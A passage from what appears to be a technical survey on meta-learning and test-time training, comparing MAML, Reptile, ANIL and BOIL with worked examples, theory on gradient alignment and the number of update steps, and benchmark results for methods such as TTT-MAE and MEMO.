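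Published MAML accuracies include the effect of some adaptation to unlabelled test images. Finn and colleagues classified all of a task's test images together, so the images shared batch-normalisation statistics, much like the re-estimation described in the previous section. Nichol and colleagues tested Reptile with and without this sharing. On MiniImageNet, it raised accuracy from 47.1% to 50.0% with one example per class, and from 62.7% to 66.0% with five. These gains are larger than the differences between MAML and first-order MAML on the same benchmark.

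### A two-task example

Take a model with one parameter θ and two tasks, each with loss (a/2)(θ − c)², where c is the task's best parameter value. The slow task has a = 1 and c = 0, and the fast task has a = 3 and c = 4. A gradient step with an inner step size of 0.25 multiplies the distance to a task's optimum by 1 − 0.25a, so it leaves 75% of the distance on the slow task and 25% on the fast one.

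Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. The solution is the average of the two optima with weights 1 and 3, which is θ = 3. One-step MAML minimises the sum of the losses after the step, so each weight is multiplied by the square of the fraction of distance that remains:

slow task: 1 × 0.75² = 0.5625; fast task: 3 × 0.25² = 0.1875; θ = (0.1875 × 4)/0.75 = 1.

First-order MAML omits one of the two factors, which makes the weights equal and puts the start at θ = 2.

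| Training method | Start θ | Total loss before any update | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6 | 2.625 | 0.014 |
| First-order MAML | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.006 |
| One-step MAML | 1 | 14 | 1.125 | 0.002 |

MAML starts near the slow task's optimum because the fast task can cover a long distance in one step. Before any update, MAML's total loss is 14, more than twice that of joint training. After one step, it is less than half that of joint training. After ten steps, it is about a ninth of joint training's, but both losses are so small that the difference between them is close to zero.

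The number of inner steps in training also affects the result. MAML trained for two steps would start at θ = 0.14. If the user then had time for only one step, the total loss would be 1.40, compared with 1.125 from the initialisation trained for one step. Reptile stays close to joint training when the number of steps is small. Its starting point is 3 with one step and about 2.06 with ten, and it approaches 2, the midpoint between the two optima, as the number of steps grows. This agrees with an informal argument by Nichol and colleagues that Reptile moves towards a point close to every task's solution.

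Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, analyse the same situation for linear regression with any number of tasks. They find that MAML substantially outperforms joint training only when some tasks are much slower to learn than others, and the optima of the slow tasks lie close together and far from those of the fast tasks. If the inner step uses enough examples, the ratio of joint training's excess error to MAML's is roughly 1 + R²/r, where R is the distance between the centres of the two groups and r is the spread of the slow tasks' optima. In one illustration, where the slow tasks learn at a fifth of the speed of the fast ones, the ratio is about 3. If all tasks learn at the same speed, the two methods choose the same start. In the example above, equal values of a would put both at θ = 2.

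The example assumes that the inner steps use the true loss, as though the user had unlimited labelled data. With a small support set the gradient is noisy, which changes the best initialisation. By Collins and colleagues' formula, if each inner step used ten random examples, the weights would become 0.575 and 0.525, and MAML would start at about 1.9 instead of 1. Test-time methods depart further from this assumption because their steps follow a different loss, such as rotation error or entropy, whose minimum may be somewhere else.

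The example also tests MAML on the tasks it trained on. Suppose a third task has a = 1 and its optimum at c = 6. One step from the joint start of 3 leaves a loss of 2.53, while one step from MAML's start of 1 leaves 7.03. MAML does worse here because specialising for the first two tasks moved its start further from the new optimum.

### Rapid adaptation or reusable features

In the one-parameter example, MAML gains from where it starts. In a deep network, it may also gain by learning good features that need hardly any adaptation. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested these two explanations in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* They trained a small network with four convolutional layers on MiniImageNet using ordinary MAML, then froze some of the layers in the inner loop at test time. Freezing all four, so that only the final classification layer could adapt, lowered one-shot accuracy from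 46.9% to 46.3% and five-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a layer's outputs before and after adaptation was above 0.9 for the convolutional layers and below 0.5 for the final layer.

The final layer has to change because each task reassigns its classes to the outputs, so an output that means "dog" in one task may mean "airplane" in the next. Raghu and colleagues therefore proposed ANIL (almost no inner loop), which adapts only the final layer in both training and testing. It matched MAML on their benchmarks, with 46.7% and 61.5% on MiniImageNet, and was on average 1.7 times faster per training iteration and 4.1 times faster at test time. They then removed the final layer and classified each test image by how similar its features were to those of the labelled examples. This reached 48.0% and 62.2% with no gradient steps at test time.

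The inner loop still mattered during training. Raghu and colleagues applied the same similarity rule to features from networks trained in other ways. One-shot accuracy was 48.4% after MAML training, 39.7% after ordinary classification on all the training classes, and 26.5% after joint training on the tasks with no inner loop. An untrained network with random features got 32.9%. Without an inner loop to re-align the final layer, the same output has to represent different classes in different tasks, which makes the features worse. These results suggest that MAML's benefit on MiniImageNet comes mostly from the features that the outer loop produces.

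Some theory supports the feature-reuse account. *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* (2022) proves that, for linear models whose tasks share a set of features, ANIL and its first-order version recover those features. Recent reviews, including *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the related-work section of *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, still treat feature reuse as the standard account.

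In *BOIL*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) object that reuse works only to the extent that new tasks resemble the old ones. Their method reverses ANIL by updating the convolutional layers in the inner loop and leaving the final layer fixed, so the features have to move to the correct side of unchanged class boundaries. When trained on photographs of cars and tested on MiniImageNet, BOIL reached a one-shot accuracy of 33.7%, compared with 27.0% for MAML and 28.7% for ANIL. From MiniImageNet to cars, the gain over MAML was smaller, at 36.1% compared with 33.6%. But the largest gain came without any change of domain. With five examples per class, and cars used for both training and testing, BOIL reached 75.2% and MAML 53.2%.

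These results show that adapting the features can help, but not how much. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL better than the two methods they compared it with. They also used an inner learning rate of 0.5 for the small network, while Raghu and colleagues used 0.01. Settings like this partly determine how far the features move during adaptation, so the small movement Raghu and colleagues measured is not a fixed property of MAML.

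How much the features change during adaptation also depends on the tasks. In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) generated regression tasks from random four-layer networks, varying the weights of the first three layers so strongly from task to task that a fixed set of features could not serve them all. After ordinary MAML training, the features changed much more during adaptation than on MiniImageNet. The change was 0.36 in one experiment, on a scale where 0 means no change, compared with about 0.1 in the earlier work. Raising the number of inner steps from 1 to 32 then made little difference to the features or the error.

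Miranda and colleagues also found that MAML can overfit to its training tasks. With only 200 training functions, the loss on new tasks eventually rose while the training loss kept falling. This did not happen with an unlimited supply of functions, but they also switched to sine waves for that test, so the number of tasks was not the only difference.

Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn, in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, start from the feature-reuse finding and ask why plain fine-tuning, which also reuses features, can beat MAML on unfamiliar data. Ordinary pre-training optimises performance before any update, Reptile optimises it along the whole sequence of steps, and MAML optimises it only after the last step. They found that pre-training produced more varied and more discriminative features, while MAML and Reptile specialised in fast learning on tasks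 like those in training. Some later work tries to widen the range of tasks MAML can handle. For example, Babu (2025), in *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures*, reports that hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network, generalise better than standard networks after MAML training.

The dispute matters less for test-time training than it may appear to. Few-shot learning introduces new classes, so the final layer must change, but the features often need not. Under a covariate shift such as fog, the classes stay the same and the problem lies in the features. The 2020 method therefore updates the shared feature extractor and leaves the classification branch alone, which is closer to BOIL than to ANIL. So a finding that features barely change on MiniImageNet is weak evidence that they need not change in fog.

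### Differences from test-time training

Test-time training and MAML both end with a few gradient steps on new data, but they train the model differently beforehand and need different information to take those steps.

| | Test-time training (2020 form) | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| What training optimises | Main loss plus auxiliary loss, both before any update | Main loss after one or a few inner steps |
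| Labels during adaptation | None; the auxiliary task makes its own from the input | A few correct labels for each new task |
| What it assumes about future tasks | The classes stay the same, and the auxiliary task still gives useful gradients under the new conditions | New tasks resemble the training tasks, though their classes may be new |
| Training cost | One more branch and one more loss | Inner steps for every task, plus second derivatives unless a first-order version omits them |
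| With no update | An ordinary classifier, trained to be accurate as it stands | Possibly poor: in few-shot classification, no output has a fixed meaning until the update |

The choice of method depends on whether labels are available at deployment. MAML's usual inner loop needs labelled examples, so it cannot run on unlabelled images from a camera in fog. Test-time training in its original form does not use labels, even when a few labelled examples are available. If a user may lack the time or computing power for an update, a model trained to work without one is also safer.

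### An unlabelled inner loop with a labelled outer loop

The two approaches can be combined, because labels are missing only at test time. During training the developer has them. The inner loop can therefore use an unlabelled loss ℓ_s, such as rotation error, and the outer loop can use the labels to check whether the inner step improved classification:

min over θ of Σ_i L(θ − α∇ℓ_s(θ; x_i); x_i, y_i).

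Here x_i is a batch of training inputs and y_i their labels. At test time only the inner step runs, as in test-time training. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form of this hybrid, and *MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) applies it to adaptation on single images. The hybrid does not need separate support and query sets. MAML separates them so that the model cannot do well by memorising labels from the inner loop, but the hybrid's inner loop uses no labels.

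For a small step, the objective is approximately

L(θ) − α∇L(θ) · ∇ℓ_s(θ).

Meta-training lowers the classification loss and also pushes the classification and auxiliary gradients towards similar directions. Joint training on the two losses has no term that encourages this alignment, so any agreement between the gradients is a by-product of the shared layers.

Dropping the second derivatives does more harm here than in ordinary MAML, where the inner and outer losses are the same function on different batches. According to Nichol and colleagues' analysis, MAML's two second-derivative terms are equal on average, so omitting one only halves their weight. In the hybrid, the two terms differ. A first-order version can still adjust the classification gradient to suit the auxiliary one, but it loses the term that adjusts the auxiliary gradient. The classification loss then provides no gradient to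 an auxiliary branch that the classifier doesn't use, so the branch cannot learn to produce more helpful updates.

The hybrid also requires training data that contain shifts. The developer can group the data by source, such as by writer for handwriting, or distort each batch of images differently. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues expect good results in theory when the groups seen at test time come from the same distribution as the training groups. Tests on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C deliberately violate this condition, so the hybrid's gain there depends on how well the adaptation it learned from other distortions carries over to noise, blur and fog.

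## Theory: when an update helps and how many steps to take

The hybrid objective in the previous section pushes the gradients of the classification and auxiliary losses towards similar directions. Sun and colleagues had already shown that ordinary test-time training depends on the same alignment, in a theorem that covers one gradient step on one unlabelled input. More recent theory mostly concerns a model that has some solved examples in its prompt. The labels in those examples give the update a sensible direction on average, and the harder problem is knowing how many steps to take.

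### Gradient alignment

Sun and colleagues begin with a regression model that has two linear layers. A matrix A turns the input x into features, a vector v turns the features into the main prediction v·Ax, and a second vector w turns the same features into an auxiliary prediction w·Ax. Write e_m and e_s for the main and auxiliary errors, each the true value minus the prediction. A gradient step of size η on the squared auxiliary loss changes A, which moves the main prediction by

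η e_s (v·w) ‖x‖².

A user can calculate this movement because the auxiliary task generates its own labels. The movement helps only if it has the same sign as e_m, which the user does not know. Suppose v·w and ‖x‖ are both 1, the auxiliary error is 0.5 and the main prediction is 1.5. A step of size 0.1 raises the main prediction to 1.55, whatever the true value is. If the true value is 2, this step improves the prediction, and a step of size 1 would make it exact. If the true value is 1, every positive step makes the prediction worse.

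In this model, the inner product of the two gradients with respect to A is e_m e_s (v·w) ‖x‖², so a small step helps exactly when the inner product is positive. The theorem extends the result to any main loss L that is convex and β-smooth, where β limits how quickly the gradient can change. It also assumes that neither gradient is ever longer than G. If the inner product of ∇L and the auxiliary gradient ∇ℓ_s exceeds a threshold ε > 0, one auxiliary step of size η = ε/(βG²) is certain to lower L on that input. The reason is the inequality

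L(θ − η∇ℓ_s) ≤ L(θ) − η ∇L · ∇ℓ_s + (η²β/2) ‖∇ℓ_s‖².

The middle term is the gain from moving in a helpful direction, and the last term is the most that curvature can reduce this gain. With the stated step size, the loss falls by more than ε²/(2βG²). Weak alignment therefore guarantees only a small improvement, since halving ε halves the safe step and cuts the guaranteed gain to a quarter.

The inequality needs only smoothness. Convexity gives the converse, that no step along the auxiliary gradient can lower the main loss if the inner product is negative. Deep networks are not convex, and many are not smooth. Even where a bound β exists, it may be so large that the guaranteed step is too small to matter. The theorem also covers only one step, whereas the episodic method takes ten, and the gradients change between steps.

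Sun and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a deep image classifier, using 75 corrupted test sets, one for each combination of corruption type and severity. For each set they computed the average inner product of the two gradients on the shared layers and compared it with the reduction in error from test-time training. The correlation was 0.93 for episodic updates and 0.89 for online updates.

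These correlations are high, but corruption severity may account for part of them. Badly corrupted images tend to produce large losses and large gradients, and they also leave more errors to correct. The inner product of two gradients grows with their lengths as well as their alignment, so it could rise with severity even if alignment stayed the same. Each data point is also an average over a whole test set, so the correlations don't show whether alignment predicts which individual images benefit.

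### Why the condition needs labels

We cannot use this condition to decide whether to update on a new image, because ∇L depends on the correct label. Averaging the gradient over the possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities, does not help, because that average is always zero for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For example, if a classifier choosing between A and B gives A a probability of 0.60, the gradient of its loss with respect to A's logit is −0.40 when the answer is A and 0.60 when it is B, and 0.60 × (−0.40) + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.

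An update chosen without the label can lower a model's expected loss on an input only if the model's probabilities for that input are wrong. Distribution shift is a common cause of such errors, but a model can also be wrong about particular inputs without any shift. Hübotter and colleagues attribute gains on familiar data to specialisation.

The auxiliary loss needs no labels, but it is an imperfect substitute for the main-task loss. In informal tests, Sun and colleagues found that about 80% of test images had a rotation loss below a chosen threshold. Updating only on the other 20% gave similar results to updating on every image, because that 20% included most of the wrong predictions. A high rotation loss therefore suggests that a prediction may need correcting, but it does not show that the rotation gradient will correct it.

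### When entropy minimisation helps

Entropy also depends only on the input, so the alignment condition applies to it as well. For a single image with two classes, an entropy step only makes the existing prediction more confident, so the two gradients agree exactly when that prediction is right. On a batch, the outcome depends on the gradients for the shared parameters. In the earlier example of three images with logits of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2, one entropy step of size 5 raised the shared shift b by 0.62. Whether that step helps depends entirely on the labels:

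| True classes of the three images | Gradient of the classification loss | Average loss before → after | Correct predictions before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | −0.33 | 0.44 → 0.27 | 2 → 3 |
| A, A, B | −0.0004 | 0.37 → 0.41 | 3 → 2 |
| A, B, B | +0.33 | 0.70 → 0.95 | 2 → 1 |

The model starts with two correct predictions in both the first and last rows, but the update helps in one and hurts in the other. Good initial accuracy is therefore not enough for entropy minimisation to succeed. The change that makes the confident predictions more confident must also correct the wrong ones, which is less likely when a shift affects each class differently.

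In the second row the two gradients agree, yet the loss goes up. The classification loss is convex and smooth in b (β = 1/4), so the inequality applies directly. It guarantees that the loss falls for any step size below about 21 in the first row, but only below about 0.03 in the second. The step size used here was 5. A real network has thousands of adjustable scales and shifts, so the two gradients can agree for some parameters and conflict for others.

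### The number of steps as shrinkage

Wakayama (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training*, considers a language model that receives n labelled examples and a query, and takes a few gradient steps on the examples before answering. The analysis starts from the error the model makes on each example when given only the others. Part of each error is signal, a real difference between the new task and the model's prior expectations, and the rest is noise, such as a wrong label.

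The analysis replaces the network with a linear approximation around its pre-trained parameters. An n × n matrix K then describes how an update spreads between examples, with each entry measuring how similarly a small parameter change affects two of the outputs. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the examples, and gradient descent corrects each pattern independently, at a speed set by its eigenvalue λ. With a scaled step size ρ, every step removes a fraction ρλ of the remaining error, so after T steps the model has fitted

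g_T(λ) = 1 − (1 − ρλ)^T.

Fitting the whole error would also fit the noise. If the signal in a direction has variance τ²λ and the noise has variance σ², fitting a fraction g of the error leaves an expected squared error of

τ²λ(1 − g)² + σ²g².

The first term is the signal the update missed, and the second is the noise it fitted. The best fraction is g* = λ/(λ + λ*), where λ* = σ²/τ² is the noise-to-signal ratio. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it scales down the correction estimated from the data. Taking fewer steps shrinks the correction more.

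Take ρ = 0.5, τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.5, so that λ* = 0.5, and consider a fast direction with λ = 1 and a slow one with λ = 0.1:

| Steps | Fraction fitted, fast | Fraction fitted, slow | Expected error, fast | Expected error, slow | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.092 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.344 | 0.086 | 0.430 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.398 | 0.084 | 0.482 |
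| 4 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.443 | 0.084 | 0.527 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.500 | 0.219 | 0.719 |
| Ideal | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.417 |

The fast direction reaches its ideal fraction between steps 1 and 2, and the slow direction between steps 3 and 4, so no single step count suits both. Two steps is the best compromise here, with a total error only slightly above the ideal. After 20 steps both directions are overfitted, and the error in the slow direction is more than twice what it was with no update.

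Wakayama proves that taking a given number of steps is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a particular prior, an assumption made in advance about how large the correction is likely to be. In the example, the true variance of the correction in the fast direction is 1. One step corresponds to a prior variance of 0.5, two steps to 1.5, and twenty steps to more than 500,000. With a variance that large, the prior has almost no effect and the examples determine the correction.

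When the steps are small, the learning rate and the number of steps matter mainly through their product. This agrees with a preliminary result from Sun and colleagues, who found that one rotation step at a learning rate of 0.01 worked almost as well as ten steps at 0.001. The ideal value of ρT for one direction is then approximately

(1/λ) ln(1 + λ/λ*),

which is 1.10 for the fast direction and 1.82 for the slow one. Wakayama also shows that the ideal shrinkage for all directions at once equals an average over many stopping times, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ*. A single run with one stopping point can only approximate this average, and the approximation tends to be worse when the speeds differ widely.

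### Why a fixed step count fails

The best number of steps also depends on the noise. Suppose the next prompt has unreliable labels, so that σ² rises from 0.5 to 5 while everything else stays the same. The ideal fraction of the error to fit in the fast direction then falls from 0.67 to 0.17. One step fits half, which is too much, and raises the expected squared error from 1.0 to 1.5. Two steps, the best choice for the cleaner prompt, raise it to 2.9.

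Wakayama proves more generally that if two test conditions have different noise-to-signal ratios, no fixed step count can be optimal for both. Wakayama relates this to reports that adaptation methods are sensitive to the number of steps, a sensitivity that later experiments measure directly. Taking unlimited steps does not solve the problem, because it produces the full least-squares fit. When the update can move the predictions in at least three independent directions, a shrunken version of that fit has a lower expected error.

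Test-time training often updates only a few of the model's parameters, such as the weights in some attention heads. Every correction must then be a combination of the directions those parameters can produce, so no number of steps can remove an error outside their span.

### Directions that matter to the query

Correcting the model on the examples is useful only if it improves the answer to the query. In the linear approximation, a vector k_x describes how strongly an update that changes the output on each example also changes the output on the query x. The expected squared gap between the adapted answer and the best possible one is

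Σ_i (τ²λ_i + σ²)(u_i · k_x)² [q_T(λ_i) − 1/(λ_i + λ*)]²,

where u_i is the i-th eigenvector of K and q_T(λ) = g_T(λ)/λ. The bracket is zero if the update has fitted the ideal fraction in that direction. The factor (u_i · k_x)² measures the direction's relevance to the query, and it is zero for a pattern of errors that has nothing to do with the query. A model can therefore fit its examples almost perfectly and give the same answer as before. If it does so by absorbing noise in relevant directions, the answer gets worse.

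Wakayama uses this formula to choose which attention heads to update. The resulting rule scores each head by how much of the correction needed for the query it could recover from the examples, discounting what other heads already explain. Computing the score requires one extra backward pass from the query's output. The usual approach might be to pick the heads that best explain the errors on the examples.

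### Choosing the steps from the prompt

The right number of steps depends on the noise level, which is unknown, but the errors on the examples give some information about it. Each step count T has an equivalent prior, which implies that the errors in a direction with eigenvalue λ have variance σ²/(1 − ρλ)^T. For the fast direction in the example, this is 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 after zero, one, two and three steps, while the true variance is 1.5. The Bayesian evidence, which measures how probable the observed errors are under each prior, favours two steps on average, and two steps also gives the lowest expected error in that direction.

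A theorem limits how far this selection can overfit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true score of the chosen step count is worse than its observed score by at most

√(v(ln M + ln(1/δ))/n),

where M is the number of candidate step counts and v measures how badly the candidates can misjudge the size of the errors. The guarantee concerns the model of the errors on the examples and does not say that the answer to the query will improve. It is also loose for short prompts. With ten examples, 20 candidates that include no update, and 95% confidence, the margin is at least 0.77. In the fast direction above, the average difference in score between one and two steps is only 0.03.

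Wakayama tested the method on distilgpt2, a small language model. Each of 2,000 tasks used a hidden rule that adds a fixed number to a digit and keeps the last digit of the result. The prompt had ten solved examples, and in the noisy setting each label had a 55% chance of being replaced by a random digit. The mean squared error, on labels scaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.0747 with no update, 0.0734 with eight steps (the best fixed number) and 0.0719 with the evidence-based choice. The evidence-based choice used fewer steps on noisy prompts, as the theory predicts.

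The differences are statistically significant but small. Always answering with the average digit would give an error of about 0.102, so none of the methods came close to learning the rule. In a second test, choosing attention heads by the query-based score consistently beat choosing them at random. Choosing the heads that best explained the examples tended to improve the fit to them but did not reliably improve the answer.

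The theory depends on the linear approximation, and Wakayama's bound on the approximation error grows with (ρT)². The theory therefore covers only a few small steps, during which the model's internal features barely change. It also requires labelled examples. It doesn't cover entropy minimisation or masked prediction, because their gradients can be biased as well as noisy. The alignment theorem deals with bias, so neither theory alone gives the right number of rotation-prediction steps for a foggy photograph.

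### Updating compared with in-context learning

The alternative to updating on the examples in a prompt is in-context learning. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, compare the two in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each task is a linear rule y = x · β with d unknown coefficients and no noise. The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax function, and its prediction for a query x is

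x · WXᵀy,

where X and y hold the n examples in the prompt and W is the only trainable matrix. Pre-training on many random tasks gives W = I/(n + d + 1). With no update, the expected squared error on a new task is ‖β‖²(d + 1)/(n + d + 1). Test-time training then takes one gradient step on k further labelled examples of the same task, with the best possible step size, and lowers the error by approximately

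[k/(k + d)] · [d/(n + d)]³ · ‖β‖².

The gain increases with k and levels off, and it shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Gozeten and colleagues also calculate the error for a matrix W that starts at zero, with no pre-training. For n = 200 and d = 400, their formulas give the following errors relative to ‖β‖²:

| Examples used for the update (k) | Pre-trained start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
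| 100 | 0.608 | 0.806 |
| 400 | 0.519 | 0.515 |
| 1,600 | 0.430 | 0.224 |

The pre-trained start is better for small k, but the zero start overtakes it at about k = 360. The pre-trained matrix treats all directions equally so that it can handle any task. One gradient step can change W in only one direction, so the parts of the pre-trained matrix that do not suit this task still add error after the step. With a zero start, W contains only what the update learned about this task. The result does not apply to a MAML-style start, because the pre-training here minimised the error before any update, while MAML would take the step into account.

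The gain from updating is also larger when the pre-trained matrix suits the new task badly. If pre-training never varied the coefficients that matter for the new task, starting from zero is better than starting from the pre-trained matrix for every k. If pre-training concentrated on exactly the right direction, the pre-trained start is always better.

The comparison fixes the prompt at n examples, so it leaves out in-context learning with all n + k examples. If a model pre-trained for prompts of 600 examples received all 600 (200 + 400) as context, its error under the no-update formula would be 0.40, lower than either start achieves with k = 400. In this setting, the longer prompt gives a lower error for every n and k. Updating therefore shortens the prompt needed for each prediction, but it uses the labelled examples less efficiently than a longer prompt would.

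An experiment with TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table from a prompt of labelled rows, is consistent with this. Gozeten and colleagues updated the model on 1,000 labelled rows. The updated model with 200 rows in its prompt almost matched the original model with 1,000. The update still needed all 1,000 rows, but each later prediction took less computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. They also pre-trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on linear tasks and changed the distribution of the coefficients at test time. Pre-training helped when k was small, but a randomly initialised network did better when k was large.

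Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, study tasks of the form y = σ(β · x) plus noise. The direction β and the polynomial σ both change from task to task, but β always lies in a fixed r-dimensional subspace, where r may be much smaller than the full dimension d. Their model is a single softmax attention layer followed by a small network of width m.

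An earlier analysis of in-context learning in this setting showed that the attention layer can extract a power of β · x from the examples, but higher powers come with it. They leave a bias that remains however many examples the prompt contains. Kuwataka and Suzuki avoid the bias by using the examples to update the model and then leaving them out of the final prediction. The update estimates β and refits the output network to the new σ. For N test-time examples, the prediction error is at most of order

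1/√m + √(r√r/N),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed depends on r and not on d, because pre-training has already found the subspace. With a sufficiently wide network, the error can approach the noise level, and halving the part that depends on N takes four times as many examples.

This result shows that updating removes a limitation of one in-context mechanism, but it does not prove that a deeper transformer could not learn such functions from its prompt. The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs, fixes many of the layer's weights at zero, and uses a staged training procedure designed to make the proof possible. Kuwataka and Suzuki note that keeping the examples in the prompt for the final prediction is more efficient when there are few of them. Language-model methods that update on the examples and then reuse them as context work in this few-example setting.

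## Experiments that adapt to each input separately

Episodic experiments show how much a model can gain from updating on a single image, but the measured gain depends on the fixed model used for comparison. Test-time training changes the original training as well as adding updates, so comparing it with an ordinary classifier mixes the effects of both changes. Comparing it with the same jointly trained network, without updates, isolates the effect of the updates.

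### Rotation prediction against the joint-training control

Sun and colleagues ran this control in all their main experiments. The networks use group normalisation, and each image gets ten rotation steps.

| Test set | Plain classifier | Joint training, fixed | Joint training plus updates (TTT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no shift | 91.1% | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 65.4% | 66.7% | 69.0% |
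| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.6% | 83.3% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet, no shift | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 13.4% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Video frames | 62.7% | 63.5% | 63.8% |

On CIFAR-10-C, joint training accounted for about a third of the improvement over the plain classifier. The test-time updates helped further on all 15 corruptions, by 0.4 points (brightness) to 4.4 points (pixelation). Milder corruption left less room for improvement, so at severity 1 the updates added 0.6 points on average, on top of 0.9 from joint training.

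CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 new images that other researchers collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. People find the two sets equally easy, but classifiers do much worse on the new one. Joint training reduced error on it from 17.4% to 16.7%, and updates reduced it further to 15.9%, a net gain of 16 images. The video test uses single frames from 1,109 short clips, and the updates corrected a net of about three frames. Both gains are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

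The choice of source model mattered more than the update. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10-C test with batch normalisation, updating only on images with a high rotation loss. The updates raised the jointly trained network's accuracy from 53.4% to 64.1%. This gain is over four times the one in the table, but the updated network was still less accurate than the plain, fixed network with group normalisation (65.4%).

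They also tried adversarial logit pairing, which trains a model to resist deliberately manipulated images. Without any updates, it averaged 70.0% accuracy at severity 5, a point above test-time training. But its error on ordinary images was 16.5%, about twice that of test-time training, and it got most foggy and low-contrast images wrong.

### Images that defeat the auxiliary task

Seven classes in the video set also appear in CIFAR-10, so Sun and colleagues shrank the frames from those classes and tested the CIFAR-10 model on them. Updating the model raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. The ship class may be tiny, since its two figures match six and seven correct out of nine.

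The airplane frames, with their black margins and empty sky, show how the rotation task can fail. Margins on two sides are enough to narrow the four possible angles to two. If plain sky surrounds the airplane, the network may have to guess between upright and upside down. Suppose it gives each of those two angles a probability of 0.5 and cannot tell the two copies apart. The gradient of the rotation loss at the network's output is the predicted probabilities minus the true answer, so the gradients from the upright and upside-down copies cancel. The loss stays at 0.69 however many steps the method takes. A rule that updates whenever the rotation loss is high would select this image, but the model would learn nothing from it.

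Gandelsman and colleagues looked for classes that a classifier recognises about equally well when the images are rotated. They ran a standard ResNet-18 on ordinary ImageNet images and on copies turned by 90 degrees, discarded classes with accuracy below 60%, and kept the five whose accuracy changed least. Most of the images in these classes are views from above. Updates based on rotation prediction lowered accuracy on these classes, presumably because the network could reduce its loss only by memorising arbitrary angles. Updates based on masked reconstruction still helped. Reconstruction doesn't always help, however, and changing the auxiliary task can also remove the benefit, as Bartler and colleagues found in the MT3 study when they replaced rotation.

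### Masked reconstruction with a larger model

TTT-MAE has a much larger source model, a vision transformer with about 306 million parameters in its encoder. The averages over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5 are:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Joint training on both tasks, fixed | 26.9% |
| Encoder and head fine-tuned together, fixed | 34.4% |
| Frozen encoder with a trained head, fixed | 32.1% |
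| Frozen encoder with a trained head, 20 update steps per image | 43.3% |

The last two rows are the same network with and without updates, so the gain from updating is about 11 points, ranging from 0.8 for brightness to 19 for elastic distortion. A developer with no plans to update would have fine-tuned the encoder, though, and the advantage over that model is just under nine points. Even this probably overstates the benefit a little, because Gandelsman and colleagues left out the strong image alterations that usually accompany fine-tuning. Several of these resemble the benchmark's corruptions, so omitting them was fair in a study of unforeseen shifts, but someone who only wanted an accurate fixed model would have used them.

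The method also improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, from 15.3% to 21.3%. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, origami and other renditions, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 38.9%.

Some of the other results are small or negative. Gandelsman and colleagues ran experiments with ten steps instead of 20. At severity 1 the average gain was about two points. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.7% on elastic distortion at severity 2. It also fell from 68.3% to 67.7% on brightness at severity 5, where 20 steps would have produced a small gain.

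The gains were also small on a natural distribution shift. The Portraits dataset contains a century of American school yearbook photographs, labelled by gender. Gandelsman and colleagues sorted them by year into four equal parts, trained on one of the first three and tested on the last. Test-time updates raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.4% after training on the oldest part, from 76.5% to 76.7% after training on the second, and from 78.2% to 79.4% after training on the third. The largest gain came with the most recent training photographs, although the oldest might be expected to leave the most room for adaptation.

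Accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the reconstruction task. Hiding 90% of each test image instead of 75% reduced the average accuracy after ten steps from 39.6% to 34.8%. With 90% hidden, the updated model was almost nine points worse than the fixed one on snow.

### MEMO and the case for simply averaging

MEMO needs no auxiliary task, so it has no jointly trained model to serve as a control. It makes up to 64 altered copies of each image, and Zhang and colleagues, who introduced MEMO, tested averaging a classifier's predictions over these copies without updating the model. They also tested MEMO's mixing of normalisation statistics on its own. In the table, ImageNet-C results are mean corruption errors and the rest are error percentages, so lower is better throughout.

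| Source model and test set | Fixed | Averaging only | Statistics only | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, CIFAR-10-C | 22.5 | 19.9 | not reported | 19.6 |
| ResNet-26, CIFAR-10.1 | 18.4 | 14.8 | not reported | 14.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 76.7 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
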